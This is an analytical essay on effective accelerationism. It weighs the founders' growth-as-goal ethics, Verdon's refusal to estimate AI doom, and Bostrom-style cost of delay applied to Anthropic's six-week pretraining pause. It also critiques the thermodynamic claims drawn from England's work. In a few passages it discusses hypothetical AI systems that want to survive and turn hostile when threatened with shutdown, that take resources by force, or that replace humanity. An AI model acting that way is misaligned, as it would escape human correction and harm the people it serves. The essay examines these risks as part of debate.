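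Applied to a whole civilization, this rule has a weakness that people who train AI systems know well. Always taking the steepest way up leads to the top of the nearest hill, which may not be the highest one. A civilization that burned its cheapest fuel as fast as possible would grow quickly for a few decades, but it might then suffer the collapse that Bostrom described, with no easily extracted fuel left to rebuild. Because the founders care about the very long run, they ought to prefer slower growth if it lets civilization grow further, but their four goals include no way to recognize when it would.

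AGI and space travel also follow, as means of getting more energy. If intelligence is how matter finds new sources of energy, more intelligence should find more of them. The Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a species that wants far more energy will eventually have to leave, or at least send machines. The goal refers to humanity spreading beyond the Earth, whereas the Notes describe intelligence doing so on a non-biological substrate.

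Unlike population growth, which follows from step 3 because more people use more energy, the goal of human flourishing does not follow from any of the eight steps. A cure for chronic pain that had no effect on the birth rate, the economy or energy use would help people flourish, but it would not count as an improvement by the standard of the Notes. The wording of the goal also makes growth a means to flourishing, which is close to Cowen's view and far from the "will of the universe". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon also gave a good reason to want growth that does not depend on entropy: people cooperate far more while the economy is growing, because in a shrinking one they have to decide how to split the pie.

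The founders rely on two ethical premises but state only one in the Notes. The premises can conflict. If an AGI replaced humanity and captured far more energy than we ever could, that would be progress under the eight steps but a disaster under the flourishing goal.

One comment under Mowshowitz's post describes e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default", which would let the founders avoid the conflict. On this view, markets reward AI that serves people, and killing the customers would destroy value, so acceleration will not lead there. This fits the Notes' emphasis on markets and would explain how the founders can list human flourishing beside AGI without seeing a problem. But it requires step 5 to hold without exceptions, and an AI that took resources by force would be outside the market, where prices could not constrain it. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly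 said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, and Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering", though it would be less valuable if markets guaranteed alignment.

### Hyperstition

Verdon told Fridman that e/acc's goal is for a machine made up of people, technology, capital and memes (ideas that spread from person to person) to become aware of itself and "hyperstitiously engineer its own growth". He therefore does not leave the outcome to physics. The word "hyperstition" comes from Nick Land's circle at Warwick, which joined "hyper" to "superstition" to describe fictions that make themselves real. Verdon uses it more simply, for ideas that are more likely to come true if people believe them.

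This does happen. For example, a bank might hold 20% of its deposits in cash and lend out the rest. As long as few depositors expect it to fail, few withdraw their money, and it survives. If a quarter of them come to expect failure and ask for their money on the same day, the bank runs out of cash, even if its loans were sound that morning.

Optimism can work the same way. Verdon says he would never have tried to redesign the computer chip from scratch had he not been a "slightly insane optimist", and people who had been depressed about AI have written to him that they started companies because of e/acc. Belief matters when a project needs years of effort before it shows results, but it makes success more likely only if it leads to that effort. The investor Peter Thiel, whom The New Atlantis discusses as a forerunner of this mood, complained in 2014 about "indefinite" optimists, who expect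 a better future without any idea of how it will come about.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. In 1974 chemists warned that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone layer. People believed them, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is now recovering. The effect of a frightening belief depends on what people do about it. Fear of a bank failure can cause one, because depositors rush to withdraw their money, whereas fear for the ozone layer led governments to protect it.

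Verdon treats the fear of AI as self-fulfilling, like the fear that causes a bank run. He told Fridman that the "doom mindset" is a "very fundamentally destructive force in the universe", and he told Hsu that someone obsessed with AI doom is more likely to bring it about. The idea fits the founders' view of growth. If a civilization that stops growing has lost nearly everything, then warnings about AI help cause the catastrophe when they lead people to expect the worst and therefore invest less, build less and vote for restrictions.

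The founders can now object to a warning because it does harm, without showing that it is false. But a harmful warning can still be true, just as a passenger who shouts that the ship is sinking may cause a panic and still be right.

His examples do not all support him either. On Manifold he said that researchers who worry about dangerous viruses end up exploring designs close to the worst ones, until something leaks from a laboratory. But a virus leaks because someone made it, and a pessimist who got such experiments banned would have lowered the risk, so the example supports restraint. He also warned that if AI systems come to want to survive, people who threaten to unplug them or bomb data centres will give them a reason to be hostile. This is more plausible, since a machine's behaviour might well depend on how people treat it. But it assumes that AI could become dangerous in roughly the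 way the pessimists fear.

Hyperstition, like the founders' warnings about regulation, is hard to reconcile with the claim that growth is inevitable. Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable, and shortly afterward said that the way to get a bad future is to "freak out" and "shut everything down". The two claims are consistent if physics determines only the long-run tendency, but then physics gives no assurance about the period when AI arrives, which is what worries the pessimists.

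Verdon's best example is the AI industry. He said on Manifold that people who feared superintelligent AI described it so vividly that the founders of AI companies saw it as the most useful product anyone could sell, and hired believers to help build it. He credits the "doomers" with having "spawned the current market cycle". If he is right, their pessimism brought about what they feared and sped up the technology he most wants.

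## What becomes a catastrophe when growth is the measure

E/acc's founders never wrote a definition of existential risk to replace Bostrom's. They came closest in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which warns that trying to hold civilization in a "static equilibrium" is a "recipe for catastrophic failure". Bostrom had already counted permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. But the founders differ from him on what makes a future valuable, who has to be in it, which disasters are likely, and whether a loss has to be permanent to count as a catastrophe.

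Five imagined futures illustrate the changes. The founders discuss only some of these cases, so several verdicts in the right-hand column are inferences from their measure.

| Future | Under Bostrom's definition | Under the founders' 2022 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and AI fills the galaxy | Depends on whether the AI's future is worth having | Success by the energy measure, but a failure of the separate goal of human flourishing |
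| Humans thrive for ever at today's energy use | Catastrophe (permanent stagnation), unless technology matures anyway | Catastrophe |
| The world pauses AI for fifty years and then resumes | Not a catastrophe | A loss, of a size the founders never state |
| Nobody ever builds advanced AI | Probably a catastrophe (permanent stagnation) | Catastrophe |
| A war sets civilization back two centuries | Not a catastrophe if civilization recovers | A bigger loss than the pause |

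### Explaining the verdicts

Bostrom's definition allows for machines as our successors, so if humans die out and machines spread through the galaxy, his judgment depends on what the machines' future is like. He could accept machines with friendships, curiosity and pleasures of their own, but he would call it a catastrophe if they felt nothing and covered the planets with factories that make more factories. Both civilizations could capture the same amount of free energy, which would make them equally good by that measure.

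The founders expect never to face this choice, because they think conscious machines would outcompete machines that feel nothing. One of Verdon's defenders, in the comments on *based beff jezos and the accelerationists*, says that Verdon doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, since a world with less consciousness would be worth less than a world with more. That is a poor reason for a prediction, because plenty of things happen that make the world worse. The comment does suggest that Verdon values consciousness as well as energy. But total consciousness could rise even if every human died, if enough conscious machines replaced them, so valuing it gives no reason to preserve humans either unless they matter in their own right.

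In the second future, ten billion healthy and free people use 20 trillion watts for ever. Bostrom's objection to this future concerns its technology, and energy use is only a rough guide to that. An LED lamp gives as much light as an old filament bulb on about a sixth of the electricity, and engineers might keep making such savings for a very long time. If civilization reached technological maturity on 20 trillion watts, it would no longer be stagnant in Bostrom's sense, though he might still ask why it left so much of its potential unused. By the founders' measure, it would still be a catastrophe, because its energy use would not have grown. Someone who thinks ten billion good lives at a time are enough could accept Bostrom's definition and still deny that a plateau is a catastrophe, but could not do so under the founders' measure.

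Unlike the plateau, the pause and the war end, so neither is the permanent loss that Bostrom requires, but their effects on the Kardashev scale are very different. If energy use kept growing at 2% a year while AI research stood still, humanity would use 2.7 times as much energy at the end of the pause as at the start, and K would have risen from 0.73 to 0.77. A war that returned energy use to its 1820s level, perhaps 0.7 trillion watts, would cut K to about 0.58. Anyone who cares about growth should fear that war far more than the pause, and would have reason to support a pause that made such a war much less likely.

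The founders don't say that a halt in growth must be permanent to count as a catastrophe. They do write that a system under rigid central control falls behind an adaptive one "on sufficiently long timescales", but on a long enough timescale a fifty-year gap hardly matters. Their hostility to a pause makes more sense if they think it would never end. A pause might never end, since a world government strong enough to stop AI research everywhere for fifty years might also be strong enough to stop it indefinitely. So an accelerationist can keep Bostrom's definition, including permanence, and argue that pauses tend to become permanent. Evidence could count for or against that claim.

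The same is true of the future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI. Bostrom and the founders can agree that it would be a catastrophe, assuming that humanity has no other route to technological maturity, and still disagree about what to do, because they assign different probabilities to destruction and stagnation. In 2002 Bostrom thought that civilization was much more likely to be destroyed than to stall. A contributor to *what is up with e acc*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks most of the movement believes the reverse. In this account, members see people who want to slow AI as they would see people who wanted to ban penicillin. They think a rogue AI is vanishingly unlikely, or at least that the lives AI should save far outnumber the expected deaths. Another contributor doubts that this is the main motive and thinks many members care more about AI as humanity's successor.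 Both motives probably exist, but someone who would welcome AI as a successor has less need to show that the risk is small than someone who wants AI to save lives.

### Verdon's fork

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon argued against slowing down. Fridman had raised the damage that AI could do through unforeseen consequences. Verdon replied that the upside was unimaginable too, and that humanity stood at "a fork in the road". On one path, people build AI, augment themselves with it, climb the Kardashev scale and settle other planets. On the other, a "hard cutoff", nobody creates these technologies and humanity forgoes all their benefits.

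Verdon presented the choice as a duty to future humans, arguing that a larger civilization could support more of them because it has a higher carrying capacity, the ecologists' term for how many individuals an environment can support. Carrying capacity does depend on technology. Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer grows the food for roughly half of the people now alive, so without it the world would probably hold billions fewer. A civilization with cheap fusion power and cities on Mars could likewise support people whom ours cannot.

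Unlike the free-energy argument in the Notes, this argument puts humans at the centre. It also depends on the disputed premise that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who will never be born can accept all its claims about carrying capacity and still feel no duty.

The bigger weakness is that the fork leaves out most of what people were arguing about. In the best-known open letter of 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Some of Verdon's opponents wanted to stop for much longer, but nearly all of them hoped somebody would eventually build advanced AI safely. Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between a cutoff and "all systems go", and Verdon answered that the market would supply the caution, since companies and consumers don't put money into things that harm them. When Fridman objected that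 markets contain manipulation and bad information, Verdon proposed free speech and the free flow of information as the remedy.

So he does accept a kind of caution, as long as governments don't direct it. He thinks that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that buyers will therefore prefer reliable systems. He expects independent auditors to appear because customers will want proof of safety. When Fridman read him a proposal that companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, he called the figure arbitrary and said that companies would spend what they needed to.

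This is reasonable for ordinary failures. If an AI bookkeeper loses a client's money, the client can sue, so the maker has a reason to fix it. Liability gives much less protection against the disasters at issue here. Extinction would leave nobody to sue. Short of that, a company worth a trillion dollars has no more to lose from causing a hundred trillion dollars of damage than from causing one trillion, because the worst it faces in both cases is bankruptcy.

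Verdon also expects the market to shape AI much as people shaped wolves into dogs. People keep running the systems that are useful to them and drop the rest, which favours systems that do what people want. Fridman raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection could favour AI systems over humans. Verdon replied that it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat humans working with AI. He may well be right for now, but the dog analogy depends on people continuing to control which systems are kept.

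### His refusal to estimate the risk

Fridman then asked for Verdon's "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI kills all or most humans. Verdon declined to give one, saying that a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future and that there are far too many of them. Humans evolved to dwell on frightening possibilities, so the futures that come to mind are a biased sample. He also repeated the point in the Notes that society is chaotic. If an error of one millimetre doubles every day, it grows to more than a thousand kilometres within a month. He added that anyone who could forecast such a system accurately would be very rich from trading stocks.

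These are good reasons to distrust a p(doom) as precise as 13.7%, but much weaker reasons to give no estimate at all, because people often have to act on rough probabilities. A family can't know whether its house will burn down, but it still has to decide whether to buy insurance. If Verdon thought AI had a 90% chance of killing everybody, the duty to future humans would require him not to build it, since extinction would leave no descendants. His choice to accelerate therefore implies that he thinks the probability is fairly low, whether or not he puts a number on it.

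In the same conversation, he also says that the laws of physics make a bigger future more likely, and that tyranny through concentrated control of AI is much more likely than scenarios out of *The Terminator*. If chaos rules out estimates of doom, it ought to rule out these probability judgements as well.

Verdon also challenges pessimists to trace a chain of events that leads to doom and give a probability for each step, and he says the chain very often contains an impossible or highly unlikely step. This is a fair way to test a single story, but it is biased towards underestimating the overall risk. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the one before, has only an 11% chance of coming true. If there were ten independent stories, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one came true would be 68%. Verdon had just complained that pessimists don't count all the possible futures,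 and his own test has the same flaw because it considers one chain at a time.

### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), published twenty years before Verdon described his fork, starts from almost the same premise and reaches the opposite conclusion. Bostrom observed that an advanced civilization could support people with the energy of stars that now shine on empty planets. He assumed about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, and about ten billion people around each star, which makes 10²³ people. On those assumptions, starting colonization a century late would lose a century's worth of those lives, or more than ten trillion potential people for every second of delay. If computers could run human minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹ a second.

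Bostrom wrote that, on these numbers, speeding up technology even slightly seems to do more good than practically anything else. Without the rest of his argument, this is a better statement of the accelerationist case than any the founders have written.

Bostrom then compared the loss from delay with the loss from failing altogether. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can cause or prevent last years or decades. Suppose that the future lasts a billion years and that each year of it is equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years, or more if the future is longer. He therefore told utilitarians to make safety "priority number one, two, three and four", and to give up speed whenever the two conflict.

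The meaning of "astronomical waste" has since shifted towards the danger that worried Nick Bostrom more. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, writers who use the phrase typically mean the cost of failing to expand into space, or of expanding badly, rather than the cost of expanding late.

His reasoning doesn't require anyone to know p(doom), only how much an action changes it. Let d be the length of a delay and T the length of the future, both in years. The delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by more than

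Δp = d / T

The formula depends on the assumptions that possible people count as much as actual ones, that a life in the distant future is worth as much as one today, and that the lives would be worth living. It also assumes that a civilization that starts late loses only the years it missed. Verdon's duty to future humans commits him to something close to the first two assumptions, so it is hard for him to reject the result.

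### Anthropic's six weeks

A delay at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, offers a real case to test this on. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that never building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. Two months later he announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. The company wanted time to guard the model against theft and improve its alignment, and no safety incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American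 companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Six weeks is 0.115 years. With a future of a billion years, Δp is 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the delay was worth it if it lowered the probability of an existential catastrophe by about one in nine billion. The conservative count gives a future of about 10³⁰ people, and the delay loses about 10²⁰ of them. That is some 14 billion times the number of people now alive, so a delay can look alarming when the total isn't mentioned.

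This assumes the worst case, in which the whole future slips by the full six weeks. The real slip was almost certainly smaller, because other companies went on training models and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continued. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. At two to three days, the break-even point falls to between one in 120 billion and one in 180 billion.

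Lifland instead argued that the delay was too small to help much. He thinks it would be best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and seek an international agreement to go slowly. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. His group estimates that if the company kept this up as AI took over its own development, it would delay the main milestones by a median of two to four weeks, much more than the six-week halt in pretraining would. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That could lower the risk without much delay.

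### How an accelerationist can reply

The figure of one in ten billion depends heavily on its assumptions. The table shows the reduction in risk that would offset a full six weeks' delay under Bostrom's assumptions and four others.

| Assumption | Reduction in risk that repays six weeks |
|---|---|
| The future lasts a billion years, and every year counts equally | 1 in 9 billion |
| The only loss is the galaxies that slip out of reach each year, at Ord's rate | 1 in 43 billion |
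| Only people now alive count, and AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 1 in 12,000 |
| Value counts for 1% less with each year that passes | 1 in 870 |
| Growth compounds at 2% a year without limit | 1 in 430 |

An accelerationist who cares about people now alive has a much better case than Verdon does. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-week delay would mean around 690,000 more deaths. Avoiding them would save as many lives in expectation as lowering the chance that all eight billion of us die by one in 12,000. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that people who care only about those who exist now, or who will exist anyway, should balance speed against safety, particularly if some of us might live long enough to enjoy the distant future. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, is also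 drawn to this argument.

One in 12,000 is still a small number. If someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the six-week delay only has to remove about a thousandth of that risk to be worthwhile. If they put the chance at one in a million, the delay wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed the risk entirely. So on this view an accelerationist has to estimate the probability of doom, because the case for delay depends heavily on it.

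Discounting gives an even higher threshold, but it weakens the argument from future people. At 1% a year, a person born 700 years from now counts for about a thousandth as much as someone born today, and nearly everyone who could live in a galactic civilization would count for almost nothing.

Unlimited compounding is the assumption closest to the founders' way of thinking. If civilization grows at 2% a year forever, a six-week delay leaves it 0.23% smaller at every later date. Energy use can't compound forever, though. At 2% a year, humanity would be using the output of a galaxy in about 2,600 years, and since the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light years across, we could not have reached most of its stars by then. Once the speed of light limits expansion, six weeks becomes a tiny fraction of the total again. Value might keep compounding after energy use no longer does, but the founders measure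 progress by energy, so they can't rely on that.

A better reply accepts Bostrom's assumptions. If a one-in-nine-billion reduction in risk is enough to justify the delay, an equally small increase is enough to rule it out. The lost time then hardly matters, and the question is whether the delay makes catastrophe more or less likely. It could make it more likely if a less careful company took the lead, or if faster growth itself lowers the risk, as some economic models suggest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he thinks the risk depends on how carefully developers build AI, so he expects extra time to help.

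Prominent opponents of a slowdown had made their case before Anthropic's announcement. Verdon's interview on Manifold, which ends with a discussion of the pause debate, dates from July 2026. In September, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, answered Amodei's call to slow down by urging developers to run "as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Huang has an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. That month, Rao (2026) used the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which argues for a slowdown on accelerationist grounds.

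On the day of the announcement, the pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) posted a reply in favour of speed on LessWrong. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. It attributes progress in AI to steadily improving computer chips and rapidly rising investment. Because investment depends on momentum, the post argues, a pause would scare investors off and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding from which the field might struggle to recover. If that is right, a temporary pause could turn into Bostrom's permanent stagnation.

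The founders' case against a pause depends on this link. A pause of several years could plausibly frighten investors, but it is harder to believe that the slump would last forever. Investment came back after the AI winters of the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Chips would also keep improving during a pause, which would make it cheaper to start again. Six weeks at one company is a much smaller shock than the pause wolajacy has in mind, and Anthropic could easily afford it. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had joined the stock market eleven days before the announcement, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

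## Whether thermodynamics supports growth as a goal

The founders' fear of stagnation depends on the claim in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that the universe "exponentially favors" futures that capture more free energy. They credit the physicist Jeremy England, who in 2013 calculated the minimum heat that anything must release when it copies itself. In 2014 he and two colleagues proposed dissipative adaptation, a related hypothesis about matter driven by an outside energy source. Other physicists have since narrowed the scope of both ideas, and neither was about economies.

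### The least heat a copy can cost

England started from a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Imagine filming every atom in some process, then waiting for the atoms to do the same thing in reverse, starting from where the film ended. Crooks showed how much rarer the reverse is:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q / kT)

Q is the heat that the process releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. A process that releases 10 kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

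Nobody can follow every atom in a bacterium, so England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, sorted the possible arrangements into groups. Group I contains every arrangement of a dish of nutrients with one healthy bacterium in it, and group II every arrangement with two. Averaging Crooks's relation over the groups gave him an inequality:

Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln [ P(I → II) / P(II → I) ]

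Here Q is the average heat released, and ΔS is the change in the entropy of everything in the dish, in units of k. Together they give the total entropy produced. The less likely a change is to undo itself, the more entropy it must produce.

England then applied this to a population in which each member copies itself at a rate g and decays back into its ingredients at a rate δ. The right-hand side becomes ln(g/δ). His simplest example is an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour. A link in RNA lasts about four years in water, so by his estimate each copy must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. A link in DNA would last some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16 kilocalories. The reaction can't supply that much, so DNA could not copy itself this way at that speed.

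The DNA example is awkward for the founders because a less durable molecule can multiply faster than a sturdier one without releasing more heat. For a given amount of entropy produced, the maximum growth rate is proportional to the decay rate δ. England noted that a replicator can succeed by being "more prone to spontaneous degradation".

England applied his argument to *E. coli*, a bacterium that can divide every 20 minutes and contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together. He needed an upper limit on the chance that a new cell would turn back into food, which nobody has ever seen happen. He reasoned that this must be less likely than all of the cell's peptide bonds breaking spontaneously, when each lasts around 600 years. That gave a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond, plus at most 10 kT for organizing loose ingredients into a cell. The measured heat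 is 220 kT per bond, less than six times the 42 kT minimum. An earlier preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), modelled the disintegration more simply and put the ratio below three.

England found it remarkable that a bacterium comes this close to the limit, but his result only sets the least heat that replication must release. Releasing more heat doesn't make replication more likely, just as burning twice the fuel it needs doesn't make an airliner more likely to cross the Atlantic. He noted that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow much faster while releasing the same heat. The speed of its chemistry probably limits its growth.

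### Death is not birth in reverse

The bound depends on a peculiar definition of decay, in which a replicator turns back into exactly the ingredients that went into it. Artemy Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that no replicator can both multiply and undergo this kind of decay at steady rates per member.

Suppose copies of a molecule turned back into their ingredients on their own. Chemical reactions run in both directions, and thermodynamics fixes the ratio of the two rates, so the ingredients would also assemble into copies without a parent. Kolchinsky shows that they would do so at least as fast as existing copies could reproduce. Having a parent would then make no difference, so the process would not count as replication.

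Real replicators do die at steady rates, but a dead bacterium becomes waste rather than turning back into sugar and oxygen. Its death is a separate process from its birth, so the heat released in one does not limit the speed of the other. *E. coli* cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. Putting that figure into England's formula lowers the minimum energy dissipated in making a new bacterium to 7.6 kT, less than a cell gets from splitting a single molecule of ATP, its everyday fuel. By England's own estimate, the entropy actually produced is more than 40 billion times larger, so the formula is no longer useful for understanding bacteria.

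*Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamics of Complex Systems, III* (2016) had already objected that death cannot be treated as the reverse of birth, and that a living organism gives off heat whether or not it reproduces.

Kolchinsky accepts and uses the same general theory as England. The inequality for groups of arrangements still holds, and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederived England's underlying relation from deterministic equations instead of random ones. But Kolchinsky's argument refutes the link between how fast living things multiply and how much heat they give off. The founders rely on that link when they write that having more entities, which consume free energy faster, is "more optimal".

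### How dissipative adaptation works

The founders take the rest of their physics from *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014), which compares two possible futures. Crooks's relation alone can't do this.

Its simplest example is a particle in the middle of three valleys separated by equal hills. Left alone, the particle is as likely to hop left as right. If an outside force makes the left valley and the hill next to it rise and fall together very fast, the particle tends to hop left when the hill is low. The left valley is low then too, so the particle gives off the difference in energy as heat when it lands. To return, it has to climb the hill's full original height, because the valley and hill move together. If the hills are 10 kT high, the particle is about 148 times as likely to hop left as right when the left hill is lowest, and about 27 times as likely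 averaged over the whole cycle.

Something similar may happen in large collections of particles. Each arrangement responds better to some rhythms than to others, just as a child's swing gains more energy from well-timed pushes. An arrangement that absorbs a strong push can get over an energy barrier into a new arrangement, and once it has lost that energy as heat, it can't easily go back. These changes accumulate until the matter looks tuned to the force acting on it. Metal beads in oil under a high voltage do something like this when they gather into branching chains that carry more current. The beads don't reproduce, and the theory doesn't require natural selection.

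For two outcomes A and B that start from the same place, Perunov and colleagues arrive at

ln [ P(A) / P(B) ] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where each Δ means the value for A minus the value for B.

| Term | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | How many microscopic arrangements count as the outcome | Disorder |
| R | The chance of the change running in reverse in the same time | Outcomes with low barriers in the way |
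| Ψ | The average heat released on the way, in units of kT | Releasing more heat |
| Φ | The correction for how much that heat varies from one path to another | Releasing heat reliably |

The founders' word "exponentially" has a real basis here, since the odds depend exponentially on the difference in Ψ. But they left out the other factors that affect the odds. Suppose outcome A releases 5 kT more heat than outcome B, which by itself makes A 148 times as likely as B. If a barrier also makes A a thousand times slower to reach and to leave, B is nearly seven times as likely as A.

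The same is true of a can of petrol, on a larger scale. Burning a litre releases about 8 × 10²⁷ kT, so the odds against the smoke turning back into petrol are too large to write out. Yet the petrol may sit in the can for months without burning, because its molecules rarely collide with oxygen hard enough to react. The heat they would release by reacting does not make such hard collisions more likely.

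Perunov and colleagues claim only that, among outcomes that are equally disordered and equally easy to reach, those that form with reliably high dissipation are more likely. That dissipation happens while the outcome is forming and need not continue afterwards. England wrote in a 2015 paper that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet" (quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*). A glass that shatters at a singer's note has absorbed a lot of energy from it, but its pieces no longer resonate. The Notes make a much stronger claim, that matter keeps getting better at capturing energy.

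### Evidence for and against

England and his colleagues tested the idea in simulations of reacting chemicals. According to Quanta Magazine, the mixture often settled into ordinary equilibrium, like a cup of coffee going cold. *the physics of lifes origins* (2017), a blog post that quotes the magazine's article, adds that from some starting conditions the mixture settled far from equilibrium and drew as much energy as possible from its environment. So the effect is possible, at least in simulation, but it depends on the starting conditions.

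*Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021) also supports England's hypothesis. In its model of a simple quantum system, the best-adapted state was the one that had absorbed the most work and then released the most heat.

*Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026) gives a more mixed result. It simulated active colloids, tiny particles that propel themselves, and found that the same particles could form either stripes, which dissipate a lot of energy, or clusters of three, which dissipate little. Without any bias towards high or low dissipation, both structures formed and lasted. Favouring runs that used more energy pushed the system towards stripes, and favouring runs that used less pushed it towards clusters.

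More dissipation can also make living machinery work worse. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, modelled kinesin, a protein that runs on ATP and hauls cargo around inside cells. They raised the concentration of ATP from 1 to 10 millimolar, roughly the range found in cells. Dissipation rose throughout, but the motor's efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then fell. In a chemical oscillator used to model the body's daily clock, the rhythm was most regular at an intermediate rate of dissipation. They also found no general link between dissipation and performance in a model of how senses adapt to a constant stimulus.

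They explain that behaviour far from equilibrium also depends on how easily a system moves between its states, which is unrelated to the direction of time and therefore to entropy production. *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) illustrates this with an organ pipe, which needs flowing air to make a sound but whose shape determines the note. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) likewise treats dissipation as only one essential aspect of such systems.

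Some physicists have looked for a universal principle by which matter produces entropy as fast as it can. Such a principle would support the founders' case better than anything England proved, but recent work mostly goes against it. In the networks studied in *Large Dense Thermodynamic Networks Nearly Minimize Entropy Production* (2025), the steady state never reaches maximum entropy production, and large, densely connected networks come close to the minimum. *Variational principles for dissipative continua* (2026) finds that a system held in a steady state by a constant drive dissipates as little as the drive allows, while a closed system that receives no work and is moving towards equilibrium dissipates as fast as its energy balance allows.

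The recent result most favourable to the founders is in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), whose model evolves to maximum entropy production. That maximum applies to the whole circuit, including the energy source, and not just to the structure that organizes itself. The paper argues that anyone who proposes such a principle has to specify which system's entropy they mean, and it acknowledges that precise experiments are still badly lacking. The founders never specify whether they mean the entropy that a civilization produces, its planet's entropy or the universe's, and these can move in different directions.

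### From molecules to planets, stars and economies

England's theory applies to matter that exchanges heat with its surroundings while something outside does work on it. As the LessWrong post points out, the theory doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it.

The Earth does qualify, since sunlight drives it and space carries off its heat, but life makes surprisingly little difference to the total. A leaf catches sunlight, makes sugar, and the tree or some animal later burns the sugar, so the energy ends up as heat. If the light had fallen on bare ground, it would have become heat at once. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, and it takes in roughly the same amount of sunlight without any life at all. (A commenter replied that trees may still absorb a little more than soil does, and the post's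 author agreed that this depends on details such as the colour of the soil.)

The same holds for a civilization that runs on sunlight. The Earth already absorbs about 70% of the light that reaches it. If people covered the planet with perfect solar panels and reached Verdon's version of Type I, the planet would absorb less than 50% more light than it does now, while human energy use would be 8,500 times higher. Capturing free energy is therefore different from producing entropy, though the Notes treat them as parts of one process. Capturing energy mostly changes what the energy does before it becomes heat, and anyone who cares about that change cares about what the energy is used for.

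On a cosmic scale, life produces far less entropy than black holes do. Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026), in *How greedy is the Universe?*, calculated how much entropy the universe has produced over time and what produced it. Giant black holes account for nearly all of it, because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. This reverses Verdon's comparison of a person with a rock. A person who gives off 100 watts for 80 years produces about 6 × 10³¹ units of entropy, while a 70-kilogram rock that falls into the black hole at the centre of our galaxy adds about 3 × 10⁵⁵.

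If the universe tended to produce entropy as strongly as the founders think, it should be full of black holes. Izaurieta and colleagues calculated the fastest black hole growth that gravity and gas would have allowed in the universe's first billion and a half years, and found that the real universe produced between a ten-millionth and a ten-thousandth of the entropy that such growth would have produced. Nearly all gas clouds break up into stars instead of collapsing into a single black hole, and each time this happens, the entropy forgone is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times the entropy produced. Entropy production peaked roughly eight to ten billion years ago and has fallen since. They conclude that dissipative adaptation fails when applied to matter held together by its own gravity.

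They leave open that a more careful principle might hold if its defenders state the constraints in advance. Lotka admitted this difficulty in 1922.

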